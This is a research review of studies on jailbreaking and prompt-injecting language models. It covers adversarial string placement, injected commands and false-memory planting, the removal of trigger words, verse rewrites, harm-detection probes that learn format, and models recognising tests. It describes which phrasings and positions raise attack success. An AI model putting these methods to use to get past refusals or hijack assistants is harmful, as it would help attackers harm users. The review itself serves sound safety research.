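Researchers have also reported that shuffling a harmful request can raise attack success on multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The request's unusual order is a better explanation than persuasive meaning, since safety training mostly covers requests in normal order. Persuasive meaning is an unlikely cause because shuffling adds no argument and damages any already in the request.

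### Optimised strings before and after the request

Attackers usually put a machine-optimised string after the harmful request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested whether that is the best place. They used a common search method to produce one set of strings to go before the request and another to go after it. They tried both sets on 100 harmful requests and five open chat models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each set in its intended position.

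| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is consistently better, and the two largest gaps are in opposite directions. The strings in the two columns come from separate searches, so the gaps reflect both the effect of position and the luck of each search.

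Moving one string between the two positions avoids that problem. Eddoubi and colleagues did this too, but they counted a request as a success if the string worked in either position, which gave the attack two tries. They conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the danger. This is true in that an attacker can try both positions, but two tries in the same position might also have raised the ASR.

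The results for strings transferred from one model to another are more informative. Strings optimised on Llama 2 to follow the request succeeded on Vicuna for 24 of the 100 requests, and moving them to the front added another 49. Strings optimised on Llama 2 to precede the request succeeded on Vicuna for 54, and moving them to the end added only 7. Both sets got a second try, so the second try can't explain the difference in gains. Strings from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the same imbalance on Vicuna, with gains of 36 to 44 requests from moving to the front and 4 to 9 from moving to the end.

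Position had a large effect on Vicuna, and even strings made for the end worked better at the front. The other four models showed no such pattern with transferred strings.

How an adversarial string works may depend on whether it comes before or after the request. Earlier work linked the success of strings placed after the request to the large share of the model's attention they receive. Eddoubi and colleagues found that when the string came first, the attack still succeeded even though attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request.

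### Source framing and presentation order

Text that an attacker plants in a document competes with the other text the model reads. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested whether a model's choice between two sources depends more on how each source describes itself or on which comes first. The study used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and contained no attacks. The model read two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and then had to choose one of the words. One text was written as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update.

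Swapping the two texts isn't enough to isolate these effects, because the model may simply prefer one of the words. Fitch therefore ran every word pair in four versions. Let e be the model's preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile", measured as the logarithm of the odds:

- e₁: the guideline comes first and recommends Agile; the update recommends Waterfall
- e₂: the update comes first and recommends Waterfall; the guideline recommends Agile
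- e₃: the guideline comes first and recommends Waterfall; the update recommends Agile
- e₄: the update comes first and recommends Agile; the guideline recommends Waterfall

The two effects are then

framing = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

A preference for the word "Waterfall" raises all four values equally, so it cancels in both formulas. The framing formula adds the values from the two versions where the update recommends Waterfall and subtracts those from the two where it recommends Agile. The position formula adds the values from the versions where Waterfall comes second and subtracts those from the versions where it comes first. In a pilot without this balancing, word preference alone produced a swing of 1.58.

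In the cleanest condition, the model favoured the fresh update over the official guideline (a framing effect of +1.054) and favoured whichever text came first (a position effect of −0.265). The framing effect was about four times as large. Each figure is half the distance between the two extremes, so changing a word's source from the guideline to the update multiplied its odds by about 8, and moving it from second place to first multiplied them by about 1.7.

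The ratio depends on the wording of the texts. Fitch ran a second version in which both texts used the same short phrase around the recommended word. The framing effect was about half as large in this version, which leaves a ratio of roughly 2.5 to 1. The model favoured the first text in all ten conditions, but the strength of this preference varied fivefold, from 0.172 to 0.884, with changes in wording alone. Fitch concludes that no one should quote the size of a position effect from a single template.

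The study uses only 13 word pairs, all from project management. It also measures the framing effect by comparing two favourable descriptions. If both made a text more convincing, the difference between them would understate the effect of either one compared with no description.

### The parts of an injected instruction

A prompt injection usually tries to dictate the outcome, so it has to do more than win a comparison between sources. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) broke injected instructions into three parts: the name of the option the attacker wants, a command around that name, and a position in the text.

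Khan and P attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options, such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral". Laya doesn't generate text, so an attacker can only try to change which option it chooses. Khan and P altered 566 synthetic items and counted how often the model chose the attacker's option on items it had answered correctly before the change. They tested the released model and several retrained ones. The main retrained version's 2,818 training examples included 109 with injected instructions.

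| Text added to the item | Released model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A command that names no option | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The option's name alone | 22.2% | 7.1% |
| A statement that the option is wrong | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| A harmless sentence that contains the name | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| A command that names the option (mean of five) | 49.6% | 24.1% |
| A claim that others had confirmed the option (mean of five) | 62.5% | 37.5% |

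A command that named no option had little more effect than an unrelated word, partly because of how the effect was measured. Such a command gives the model no reason to pick the attacker's option over the other wrong ones, so the model would rarely pick it even if the command badly disrupted its judgement. Counting every correct answer lost would have detected that disruption.

The command's contribution shows up better when a name is present. If the two parts simply added up, a command with a name should gain as much over the unrelated word as the two parts gain separately. The interaction is the excess over that sum:

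released model: 49.6 − 22.2 − 5.2 + 1.9 = 24.1 points

retrained model: 24.1 − 7.1 − 2.0 + 0.0 = 15.0 points

So the parts have a larger effect together than separately. But the harmless sentence, which contains the name and no command, accounts for much of the gain over the bare name. In the released model, putting the name into a harmless sentence added 18 points, and the commands added another 9 on average. In the retrained model, the figures were 7 and 10. Khan and P overstate the result when they write that a casual mention does as well as a command on the released model, since the figures were 40.4% for the mention and 49.6% for the commands.

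An injection can be a plain statement instead of a command. Claims that a reviewer or a customer had already confirmed the option worked better than these five commands on both models. Five other commands that Khan and P wrote for a separate test did about as well as the claims, at 59.3% and 36.3%. The choice of sentence also matters within each group. On the retrained model, those five other commands ranged from 27% to 45%, a wider spread than the gap between the averages for commands and claims.

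Even when the text stated that the option was wrong, the released model chose it about a third of the time. Khan and P compare the model to a keyword matcher, which looks for option names in the text and ignores what the text says about them. Another of their experiments suggests that name matching explains only part of the effect. When they replaced the option names with letters, so that a name in the text no longer matched any option, the average success of their newer sentences fell from 60.7% to 42.9% on the released model and from 36.8% to 26.0% on the retrained one. Most of the effect remained, presumably because the options kept their descriptions and the model could connect these to the names in the text by meaning. Pasting an option's description into the text without its name also worked, on 25.1% of items for the released model and 16.6% for the retrained one.

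Khan and P also retrained the released model on different kinds of altered text and compared each result with a control trained on the same number of extra rows, left unaltered. Injections absent from training succeeded against the control 34.3% of the time. Training on commands cut this rate by 30.0 points, and training on bare labels without commands cut it by 29.1. They conclude that the model learned to resist any added sentence that names an option, whatever its form. But training on neutral boilerplate, which names no option, also cut the rate by 15.8 points. The model may therefore have partly learned to discount any added text, much as Jia and Liang's retrained reading system apparently learned to ignore the last sentence.

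### Place and repetition

To test position, Khan and P placed a sentence imitating a chatbot's final answer at the start, middle or end of the text. On the released model, the sentence succeeded on 35% of items at the start, 46% in the middle and 51% at the end. On the retrained model, the rates were 12%, 24% and 30%.

The special role of the last token in machine-generated prompts can't explain this, because Laya reads the whole input in both directions before it chooses. Closeness to the question doesn't explain it either, because Laya receives the question and options first, and the end of the text is farthest from them. In Fitch's study the question came last, and the model favoured the text farther from it.

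Khan and P's data also contain a large exception. When they added 300 words that repeatedly named the attacker's option and quoted its description, the attack succeeded on 50% of items with the addition before the text and 14% with it after. They did not test why, but they suggest that a long addition at the front may push part of the real text out of the model's 512-token window, which would make the difference partly an effect of length.

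Repeating the sentence lowered its success rate. On the released model, one, two, four and eight copies succeeded on 51%, 49%, 43% and 44% of items. On the retrained model, the rates were 30%, 25%, 21% and 18%. Khan and P suggest that a repeated sentence looks more like noise than content. Extra copies also make the text longer, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

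All of these results come from short synthetic items and versions of one model. For comparison, an attack on AI peer reviewers targets a model that writes text. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid instructions in scientific papers so that a human saw harmless text while the model received a demand for a good review. In a closer study of Gemini 3 Flash, they varied the position, number of copies and wording of the instructions one at a time, and counted how often the score rose for papers that the model had rated below 8 out of 10 without an injection.

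| What changed | Share of papers with a higher score |
|---|---|
| Position: top, first quarter, middle, bottom | 73.4%, 58.2%, 58.2%, 91.1% |
| Copies: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 58.2%, 46.8%, 51.9%, 48.0%, 50.6% |
| Wording: five instructions | 36.7% to 100% |

The bottom was again the best position, followed by the top and then the middle, whereas on Laya the start was the worst. Repetition didn't help here either, as every repeated version scored below the single copy. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 79 papers, which would give a rate near 50% a 95% interval of about ±11 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

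Li and colleagues conclude that wording had the largest effect. Its range is the widest, but the five instructions differed in content more than in style. The one that reached 100% asked for a specific top score, while the one at 36.7% asked the reviewer to leave out negative points and didn't mention the score. On another measure, the share of reviews with fewer criticisms, the instruction to leave out negative points did best (36.7%) and the one asking for a top score did worst (27.8%). As with the named options in Laya, an instruction worked best on the outcome it named.

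Two of the five instructions are nearly a minimal pair. Both demanded only a positive review, but one first told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The version with this opening raised the scores of 73.4% of papers, compared with 84.8% for the version without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the opening, the best-known phrase in prompt injection, made the attack more effective. Li and colleagues did not test the best wording in each position, so their results don't show whether wording and position interact.

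### False memories

Some assistants save facts about a user and reuse them in later conversations. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document to get the assistant to save something false. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put the same false memories in the same documents, using either a fixed template that presented the memory as part of a user review or wording that a language model had refined over repeated trials. GPT-5.4 saved 3.0% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs with the template and 99.4% with the refined wording. DeepSeek V4 Pro saved 79.0% and 96.2%, respectively.

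The attacker wanted the assistant to save the same thing in both cases, so the difference in results came from how the attack was written. But the two versions differ in both wording and structure, and only one was produced by a search. As with the dialect attacks, the search may explain much of the difference in results.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a study of a similar attack, tested one instruction at different positions. Its results are a reason not to assume that the end of the text is generally the best place. In one setting, the injection succeeded 87.8% of the time at the top of the source and 86.7% at the bottom. In another, the rates were 73.3% at the top and 59.6% at the bottom.

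The assistant's software also affects where an injected instruction ends up, because it controls how a document is presented to the model and marked as untrusted. Pulipaka and colleagues ran models under set-ups that imitated different companies' products. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories under the set-up modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer under those modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. The same instruction at the same point in a document can therefore have different effects under different software.

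## Trigger words and writing style

An attack can look strong simply because the baseline ASR is unusually low, and the vocabulary of the plain requests can lower it. Many of these requests name the harm with trigger words, such as "steal" or "hack", which have an overtly harmful connotation and may prompt a refusal by themselves.

If a model refuses mainly because of trigger words, any rewriting that drops them will raise the attack success rate. An attack that pastes the plain request into a template keeps these words, but one that turns the request into a story or poem usually loses some of them. Researchers may then credit the story or poem for an increase that any milder wording would have produced.

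### Stock phrases in the test sets

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that this problem affects two of the most widely used test sets, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. They listed the most frequent words and short phrases in the two sets combined. Many were overtly harmful, such as "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught", used neutral words and were harmful only in context. Golchin and Wetter think that even an unskilled attacker would rarely announce a crime this way. That is plausible, but they compare the test sets with a general description of real attacks, not a sample of them.

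The stock phrases also make many requests nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter turned each request into an embedding and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request reached a threshold. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Over 45% of AdvBench requests were duplicates at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. In HarmBench, 16% of requests were duplicates at 0.85. Some of this similarity may come from shared openings, such as a command to write a tutorial, rather than from the harm requested. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that they expected to limit this effect.

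Duplicates make an ASR look more precise than it is. Keeping one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 left 207 of AdvBench's 520. For an ASR near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±4 points with 520 independent requests and about ±7 with 207. Duplicates also give extra weight to the harms the set repeats most.

### Rewriting without the trigger words

Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the overt words and phrases while keeping the harmful aim. They sent each original and rewritten request once to each of ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. They also used a third set, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewriting. The table gives the mean ASR across the ten models.

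| Test set | Requests used | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Across the thirty combinations of model and test set, the smallest increase was 44 points, for Grok 4 on HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter also report success rates of 90% to 100%, but those rates allow three to five tries, with failed requests rewritten each time, while the original requests had only one try.

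Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap either. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, which is not ideal, but its safety ratings matched the majority of three human experts on 90% of a sample of 100 responses. The rule for success was also stricter for the rewritten requests, where a response had to be both unsafe and practical in the real world, than for the original requests, where it only had to be unsafe.

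Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger words and phrases largely drive refusals. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the rewriting also moved requests into invented settings, such as a game. This changes the prompt's content as well as its vocabulary, and attack studies often attribute their success in getting past refusals to a fictional setting alone. The rewritten prompts are probably longer too.

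To separate the effects of the two changes, a tester would also need to try milder words in a real setting and overt words in an invented one, and Golchin and Wetter tested neither. If the milder words alone did nearly as well as the full rewriting, vocabulary would be the better explanation. If the invented setting alone did, the setting would be.

Another useful check would be to test models on harmless requests that contain trigger words, such as "How do I kill a stuck program?" If trigger words alone caused refusals, models should often refuse these requests too.

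Whichever change was responsible, the results still show that these models' low ASRs on the original requests do not carry over to other versions with the same harmful aims. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the original scores as evidence of safety.

### Three levels of explicitness

Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect requests varied the wording without adding an invented setting. Of its 647 harmful requests, 168 came from HarmBench, 286 from StrongREJECT and 193 from Aegis 2.0. Each request had three versions. The blunt version stated the aim without softening it, the direct version stated it plainly, and the indirect version only implied it. One version was the original request, and Karne generated the other two. Two language models and two human annotators confirmed that the versions had the same intent and were correctly ordered by directness, although the humans were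 less consistent in telling direct from blunt.

Gemma 4 31B responded eight times to each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 1.9% of the blunt requests, 11.0% of the direct ones and 52.6% of the indirect ones. It answered 9.3% of the requests in their original wording from the public test sets, close to the rate for direct requests. Karne reports that the main results also hold on a second model, Qwen3-32B.

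These differences are large enough to change how effective an attack appears. Suppose setting the requests inside a story got Gemma to answer 60% of them. The gain would be 58 percentage points over the blunt baseline, 51 over the original wording and 7 over the indirect wording. If the story worded the requests indirectly, only the 7-point gain would be a fair estimate of what the story added.

An indirect request may ask for something milder, which the model may be right to answer, so Karne graded each answer against the original request instead of the softened version. The model refused 344 requests in all eight blunt tries but answered at least one softer version of each. For 297 of these (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful, and human annotators rated nearly all of the answers harmful. Softer wording therefore led the model to give harmful help with at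 least 46% of all 647 requests.

This addresses the objection about the answers, but the model still had less information than the graders, who could see the original request. An indirect question about how a lock fails could come from a locksmith or a burglar, and a good answer would help both. A model that answers it may be giving the user the benefit of the doubt rather than failing to notice harm because a keyword is missing. The experiment shows that explicitness strongly affects refusal, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the words themselves or from the intent they reveal.

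The size of the steps is some evidence for intent. Going from blunt to direct raised the share of answered requests by 9 points, and going from direct to indirect raised it by another 42. Most of the change came when the request stopped stating its aim, not when it first became less harsh. However, Karne defined the levels by how openly they state the aim, so the direct versions may have kept many trigger words. The indirect versions may also differ in grammatical mood, since one of Karne's examples begins "how might one go about".

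### Requests for a format

Style can also raise the ASR of a harmful request that isn't written as an elaborate attack. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) divide each test request into a core intent and a style pattern. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the core intent is "healthy snacks" and the style pattern is "create a list of". They define ASR inflation as the increase in ASR when a request includes a style pattern that is irrelevant to its harmful intent.

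One study took requests from seven test sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and had GPT-4o extract the core phrase from each using only words in the request. It then sent the resulting 2,134 pairs to 36 models. The full request had a higher attack success rate than the core phrase on 32 of them. The full request raised the rate most on Mistral's models, while on Gemma and Llama models it raised the rate only a little or even lowered it.

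Xiao and colleagues conclude that published ASRs are too high because they don't measure how models respond to the harmful intent alone. Golchin and Wetter, using some of the same test sets, conclude that published ASRs are too low. Both could be right about different words in the same request, since "create a list of" may encourage compliance while "steal" encourages refusal. The conclusions also depend on the comparison each team made. Golchin and Wetter compared the original request with a fuller prompt in milder words, and Xiao and colleagues compared it with a bare phrase.

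The bare phrase is a questionable baseline because it isn't a request. A model that receives only "healthy snacks" may respond with a definition or a question about what the user wants. A bare harmful phrase would often get a harmless response even from a model with no safety training. Removing the style pattern also shortens the prompt and removes the command, so the comparison doesn't isolate style. Xiao and colleagues report that the inflation persisted when they added style patterns themselves in a separate experiment, and when they used other judges.

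They looked for a cause in the models' training. Models that paid more attention to the style pattern than to the core phrase tended to have more ASR inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456 across 35 models. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, they also counted how often pairs of adjacent words from the style patterns appeared in the instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. The overlap was greater for requests where the style pattern had raised the ASR. These are only correlations, and a phrase that is common in training may also be a clearer way to ask for something.

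Xiao and colleagues tested the cause more directly by fine-tuning copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions. The training sets differed only in the style of the instructions and the matching answers. One set asked for lists, another for poems, and others had varied styles or none. The researchers then tested each copy on harmful requests in the same range of styles.

The ASR rose sharply when the style of the harmful requests matched that of the training examples, and less when half of the training examples had no style pattern. Whether the pattern came at the start or the end made little difference. The models had apparently learned to fulfil requests for lists. The problem with the bare phrase does not affect this experiment, because the experiment compares the same harmful requests across differently trained models.

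Xiao and colleagues also found that adding a small number of safety examples in the same style as the training data protected the model better than five other defences. This fits their explanation and resembles the result from Klerings and colleagues, where varied safety examples protected against conditional requests. But Xiao and colleagues' main fine-tuning experiment used one model and training sets in which up to 100% of the examples shared a style. Ordinary instruction data are far more varied, so it is unclear how much of the inflation in the 36 released models comes from the same process.

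### Verse and prose

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested requests written as poems, as distinct from requests for poems. They had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prose prompts from MLCommons AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, into verse. They sent both versions of each prompt once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the companies and for all the models together.

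| Company | Prose | Verse | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62 points |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | 57 points |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38 points |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | 7 points |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3 points |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | 35 points |

Pairing prose requests with verse versions is a strength of the study because it keeps the subject of the request roughly the same. The comparison also shows that "universal" is too strong a word for the attack, since the attack success rate (ASR) on Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse.

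The abstract says that verse raised the ASR by up to 18 times, while the introduction says up to three times. The results by model support the larger figure, since Qwen3-Max went from 2.93% to 55.44%, or about 19 times. But that ratio is high largely because the baseline was low. Mistral's Magistral Medium rose slightly more in percentage points, from 22.92% to 77.19%, but its ratio was only 3.4.

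Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which had an average ASR of 62%. They report no prose baseline for these 20 requests, so the figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed. It also doesn't show that handwritten poems work better than automatically generated ones, because the two sets used different requests.

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that surface form alone is enough to defeat refusal, but turning a request into verse changes more than its form. The automatic poems could use metaphor and imagery, which tend to replace blunt words with indirect ones, so the trigger-word explanation applies here too. They checked that each poem kept the original request's category of harm, but two requests in the same category can differ greatly in how openly they state their aim. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of figurative language, metre,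 unusual vocabulary and narrative.

When MLCommons altered its own benchmark prompts using a variety of known jailbreak techniques, the ASR rose from 20.11% to 39.93%. Verse, a very different method, produced a similar ASR of 43.07%. This similarity makes it more plausible that much of the increase in both cases came simply from abandoning the original wording. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different judges and had different baselines.

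Verse may also make some requests too hard for a model to understand, which would lower the ASR. On the 1,200 pairs, the ASR rose by 5.0 points for GPT-5, 1.6 for GPT-5 mini and 0.7 for GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may refuse more because they cannot work out the harmful intent from the metaphors. The order is the same for the handwritten poems, but the three models gave only two, one and no unsafe responses to them, too few to mean much.

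Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, criticises the study for not testing unconventional prose, such as that of Gertrude Stein and James Joyce, which has broken syntax, unusual words and unclear references. If harmful requests in this kind of prose succeeded as often as the poems, the unfamiliarity of the text would be a better explanation than verse. Queiroz expects such prose to work even better than verse, because models can recognise a poem by its line breaks and other markers, but reports no experiment to support this.

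Queiroz also points out that the study doesn't separately vary the metre, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech in its verse prompts. Adding line breaks and metre to a request while keeping its blunt words would be especially informative. If the ASR stayed near the prose baseline, poetic form would matter much less than the change in vocabulary and explicitness.

The judging raises some doubts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems, was one of three models that judged the responses, and was one of the 25 models tested. The judges could also label a response unsafe for engaging with a harmful request, even if it gave no instructions. But Bisconti and colleagues had people label 600 of the responses and found strong agreement between their labels and the judges', so these problems are unlikely to account for most of the 35-point increase.

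### Suspicious phrasing in disinformation prompts

Attack prompts can contain suspicious phrases apart from the harmful request itself, and these may lower the ASR. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Anecdoctoring*. They collected false claims from fact-checking websites in the United States and India, grouped them into 501 narratives in English, Spanish and Hindi, and produced a prompt for each that asked a model to write a tweet. The prompts also included instructions on how to present the story, such as making it controversial. If models refused because of that phrasing, the ASR would understate how readily they write disinformation.

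The ablation removed this phrasing, changed the tweet to a news headline, or did both. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. The table gives the average ASR over the four combinations of language and country.

| Model | Tweet, phrasing kept | Tweet, phrasing removed | Headline, phrasing kept | Headline, phrasing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 76.0% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
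| GPT-4o mini | 96.5% | 84.8% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.2% | 62.3% | 82.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6% | 34.9% | 29.7% | 35.0% |

Removing the suspicious phrasing from the tweet prompts lowered the ASR by 12 to 17 points in three of the models and raised it by 4 points in the smallest. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that the disinformation itself causes the refusals, not the phrasing. The three decreases support the part of this conclusion that rules out the phrasing, since removing the cause of a refusal should raise the ASR.

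As with padded prompts, though, a lower ASR does not necessarily mean more refusals. A response that follows the instructions but is neutral or unobjectionable scores 3, which counts as a failed attack. Without instructions to be controversial, a model may write a tamer tweet and score 3 instead of 4. Reporting refusals separately would show whether they increased.

The ablation covers all four combinations of phrasing and medium, so it also shows how the two interact. For GPT-4o, removing the phrasing lowered the ASR by 13.6 points for tweets and 7.4 for headlines, an interaction of 6.2 points. The interaction was about the same for GPT-4o mini and smaller for the Llama models. Part of the interaction may arise because the headline rates were already close to 100%.

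The average effect of the medium is small, but for Llama 3.1 8B it combines large changes in opposite directions. With the phrasing unchanged, switching from a tweet to a headline raised the ASR from 39.3% to 71.7% in Hindi and lowered it from 29.4% to 7.3% in American English. These changes nearly cancel in the average, which fell by less than a percentage point.

Cuevas and colleagues attribute the refusals to content by elimination, since their ablation never changed the content itself. Their manual review of refusals provides some direct support. Models refused most often when the narrative concerned public health, such as COVID-19, and in the Indian samples when it concerned religious or ethnic conflict. But names such as "COVID-19" could also act as trigger words, or a model might refuse because the subject is sensitive, without recognising that the story is false. Asking for a tweet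 about a true story on the same subject, in the same phrasing, would help distinguish these explanations.

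## Probes and detectors that learn format

Klerings and colleagues used a probe to check whether a model still detected harm when a request's grammar changed. Researchers have also proposed using probes to filter out harmful prompts before the model answers. But a probe can learn to recognise a prompt's format instead of its harmfulness, and high accuracy on a standard test doesn't rule this out.

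### How a probe can be right for the wrong reason

To train a probe, a researcher collects prompts labelled harmful or benign and runs each one through the model. The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer, often the last, for the prompt's final token, since by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, usually several thousand. The researcher then trains the probe, which is a classifier, to separate the harmful lists from the benign ones, without changing the model.

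The harmful prompts used to train a probe usually come from one dataset and the benign prompts from another. If the harmful ones are commands and the benign ones are trivia questions, a probe that only separates commands from questions will have almost perfect accuracy. Testing on new prompts from the same two datasets can't reveal the mistake, because those prompts differ in the same way.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how far such probes generalise. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. They then took probes trained on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on new datasets. The probes correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the benign prompts in Dolly, but they detected only 0.4%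 to 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% of those in HarmBench.

The probes detected fewer than half of the harmful requests, which is worse than chance, so they had learned something that put most of these requests on the benign side. They may have relied on grammatical form, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while many AdvBench requests are commands, like many of the harmless instructions in Alpaca. The probes may also have labelled anything unlike their harmful examples as benign.

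### Harmful prompts with the harm removed

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in three studies. They began with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without access to the model's activations. On the original pairs of datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most pairs. Like the hypothesis-only baselines in natural language inference, this result shows that the datasets contain easy clues, but not that the probes use them. The result also doesn't separate format from content, because the classifier can use the harmful words themselves.

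In the next study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the prompts with harmless ones while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested the probes on these cleaned prompts and later on paraphrases that kept the harmless content but changed the phrasing. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set.

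| Model | Source of harmful prompts | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

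Cleaned prompts are harmless, so their correct label is "benign". In the top row of the cleaned column, an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe still flagged 75.6% of these prompts as malicious. A probe that understood harm would score close to 100% in every column, although Wang and colleagues write at one point that it should do worse on cleaned prompts. Across all the datasets they tried, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

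Harmful words still had some effect on the Gemma probe, since removing them got about a quarter of the AdvBench prompts past it. The test also depends on how well GPT-4o removed those words. Wang and colleagues told it to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the originals, which can produce odd text. If it missed a harmful phrase, the test would count the probe's correct detection as a false alarm.

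In the third study, Wang and colleagues examined which patterns the probes had learned. Accuracy recovered on the paraphrased prompts, and they conclude that the probes relied on instructional phrasing. This is plausible, but a probe that labels all unfamiliar text as benign would also do well on paraphrases of harmless prompts. It would have been useful to paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes missed most of those, that would show that they relied more on phrasing than on harmfulness. The poor results on unseen datasets suggest that the probes would miss them, although those datasets differ in more than phrasing.

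The other pattern was trigger words, which also affect the models' own refusals on the standard test sets. Wang and colleagues ran the probes on harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them, compared with 5% to 21% on Dolly. The difference fits the trigger-word explanation, but the two sets also differ in other ways, so it doesn't measure the effect of the words alone.

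Other types of classifier performed similarly, with 99% accuracy on the original data but only about 23% to 30% on the cleaned prompts. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, were already 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the prompts came from the original datasets, where format reveals the answer. Testing the models on the cleaned prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

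### Holding out whole datasets

Training on more varied data helps, but only partly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and benign text. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt.

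A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when Fomin mixed all the datasets together and held out random prompts, but 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time. On three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench when that one was. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had detected at most 41.7% of AdvBench. A likely reason for the difference is that Fomin's probe was trained on a wider range of data.

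Most of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could get the label right by recognising the source. Another classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Deleting the 14 internal features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Removing the directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset lowered held-out accuracy slightly on average, with a 21-point gain on one set of injection attacks and a 34-point loss on another. The clues to a prompt's source and the clues to its harm seem to overlap, so a researcher can't simply remove the format clues and leave the rest intact.

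### Recognising a test

The same confound affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety scores will overstate how safe they are in use. Researchers have looked for this ability by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with lettered answer options, so these probes may detect only the layout.

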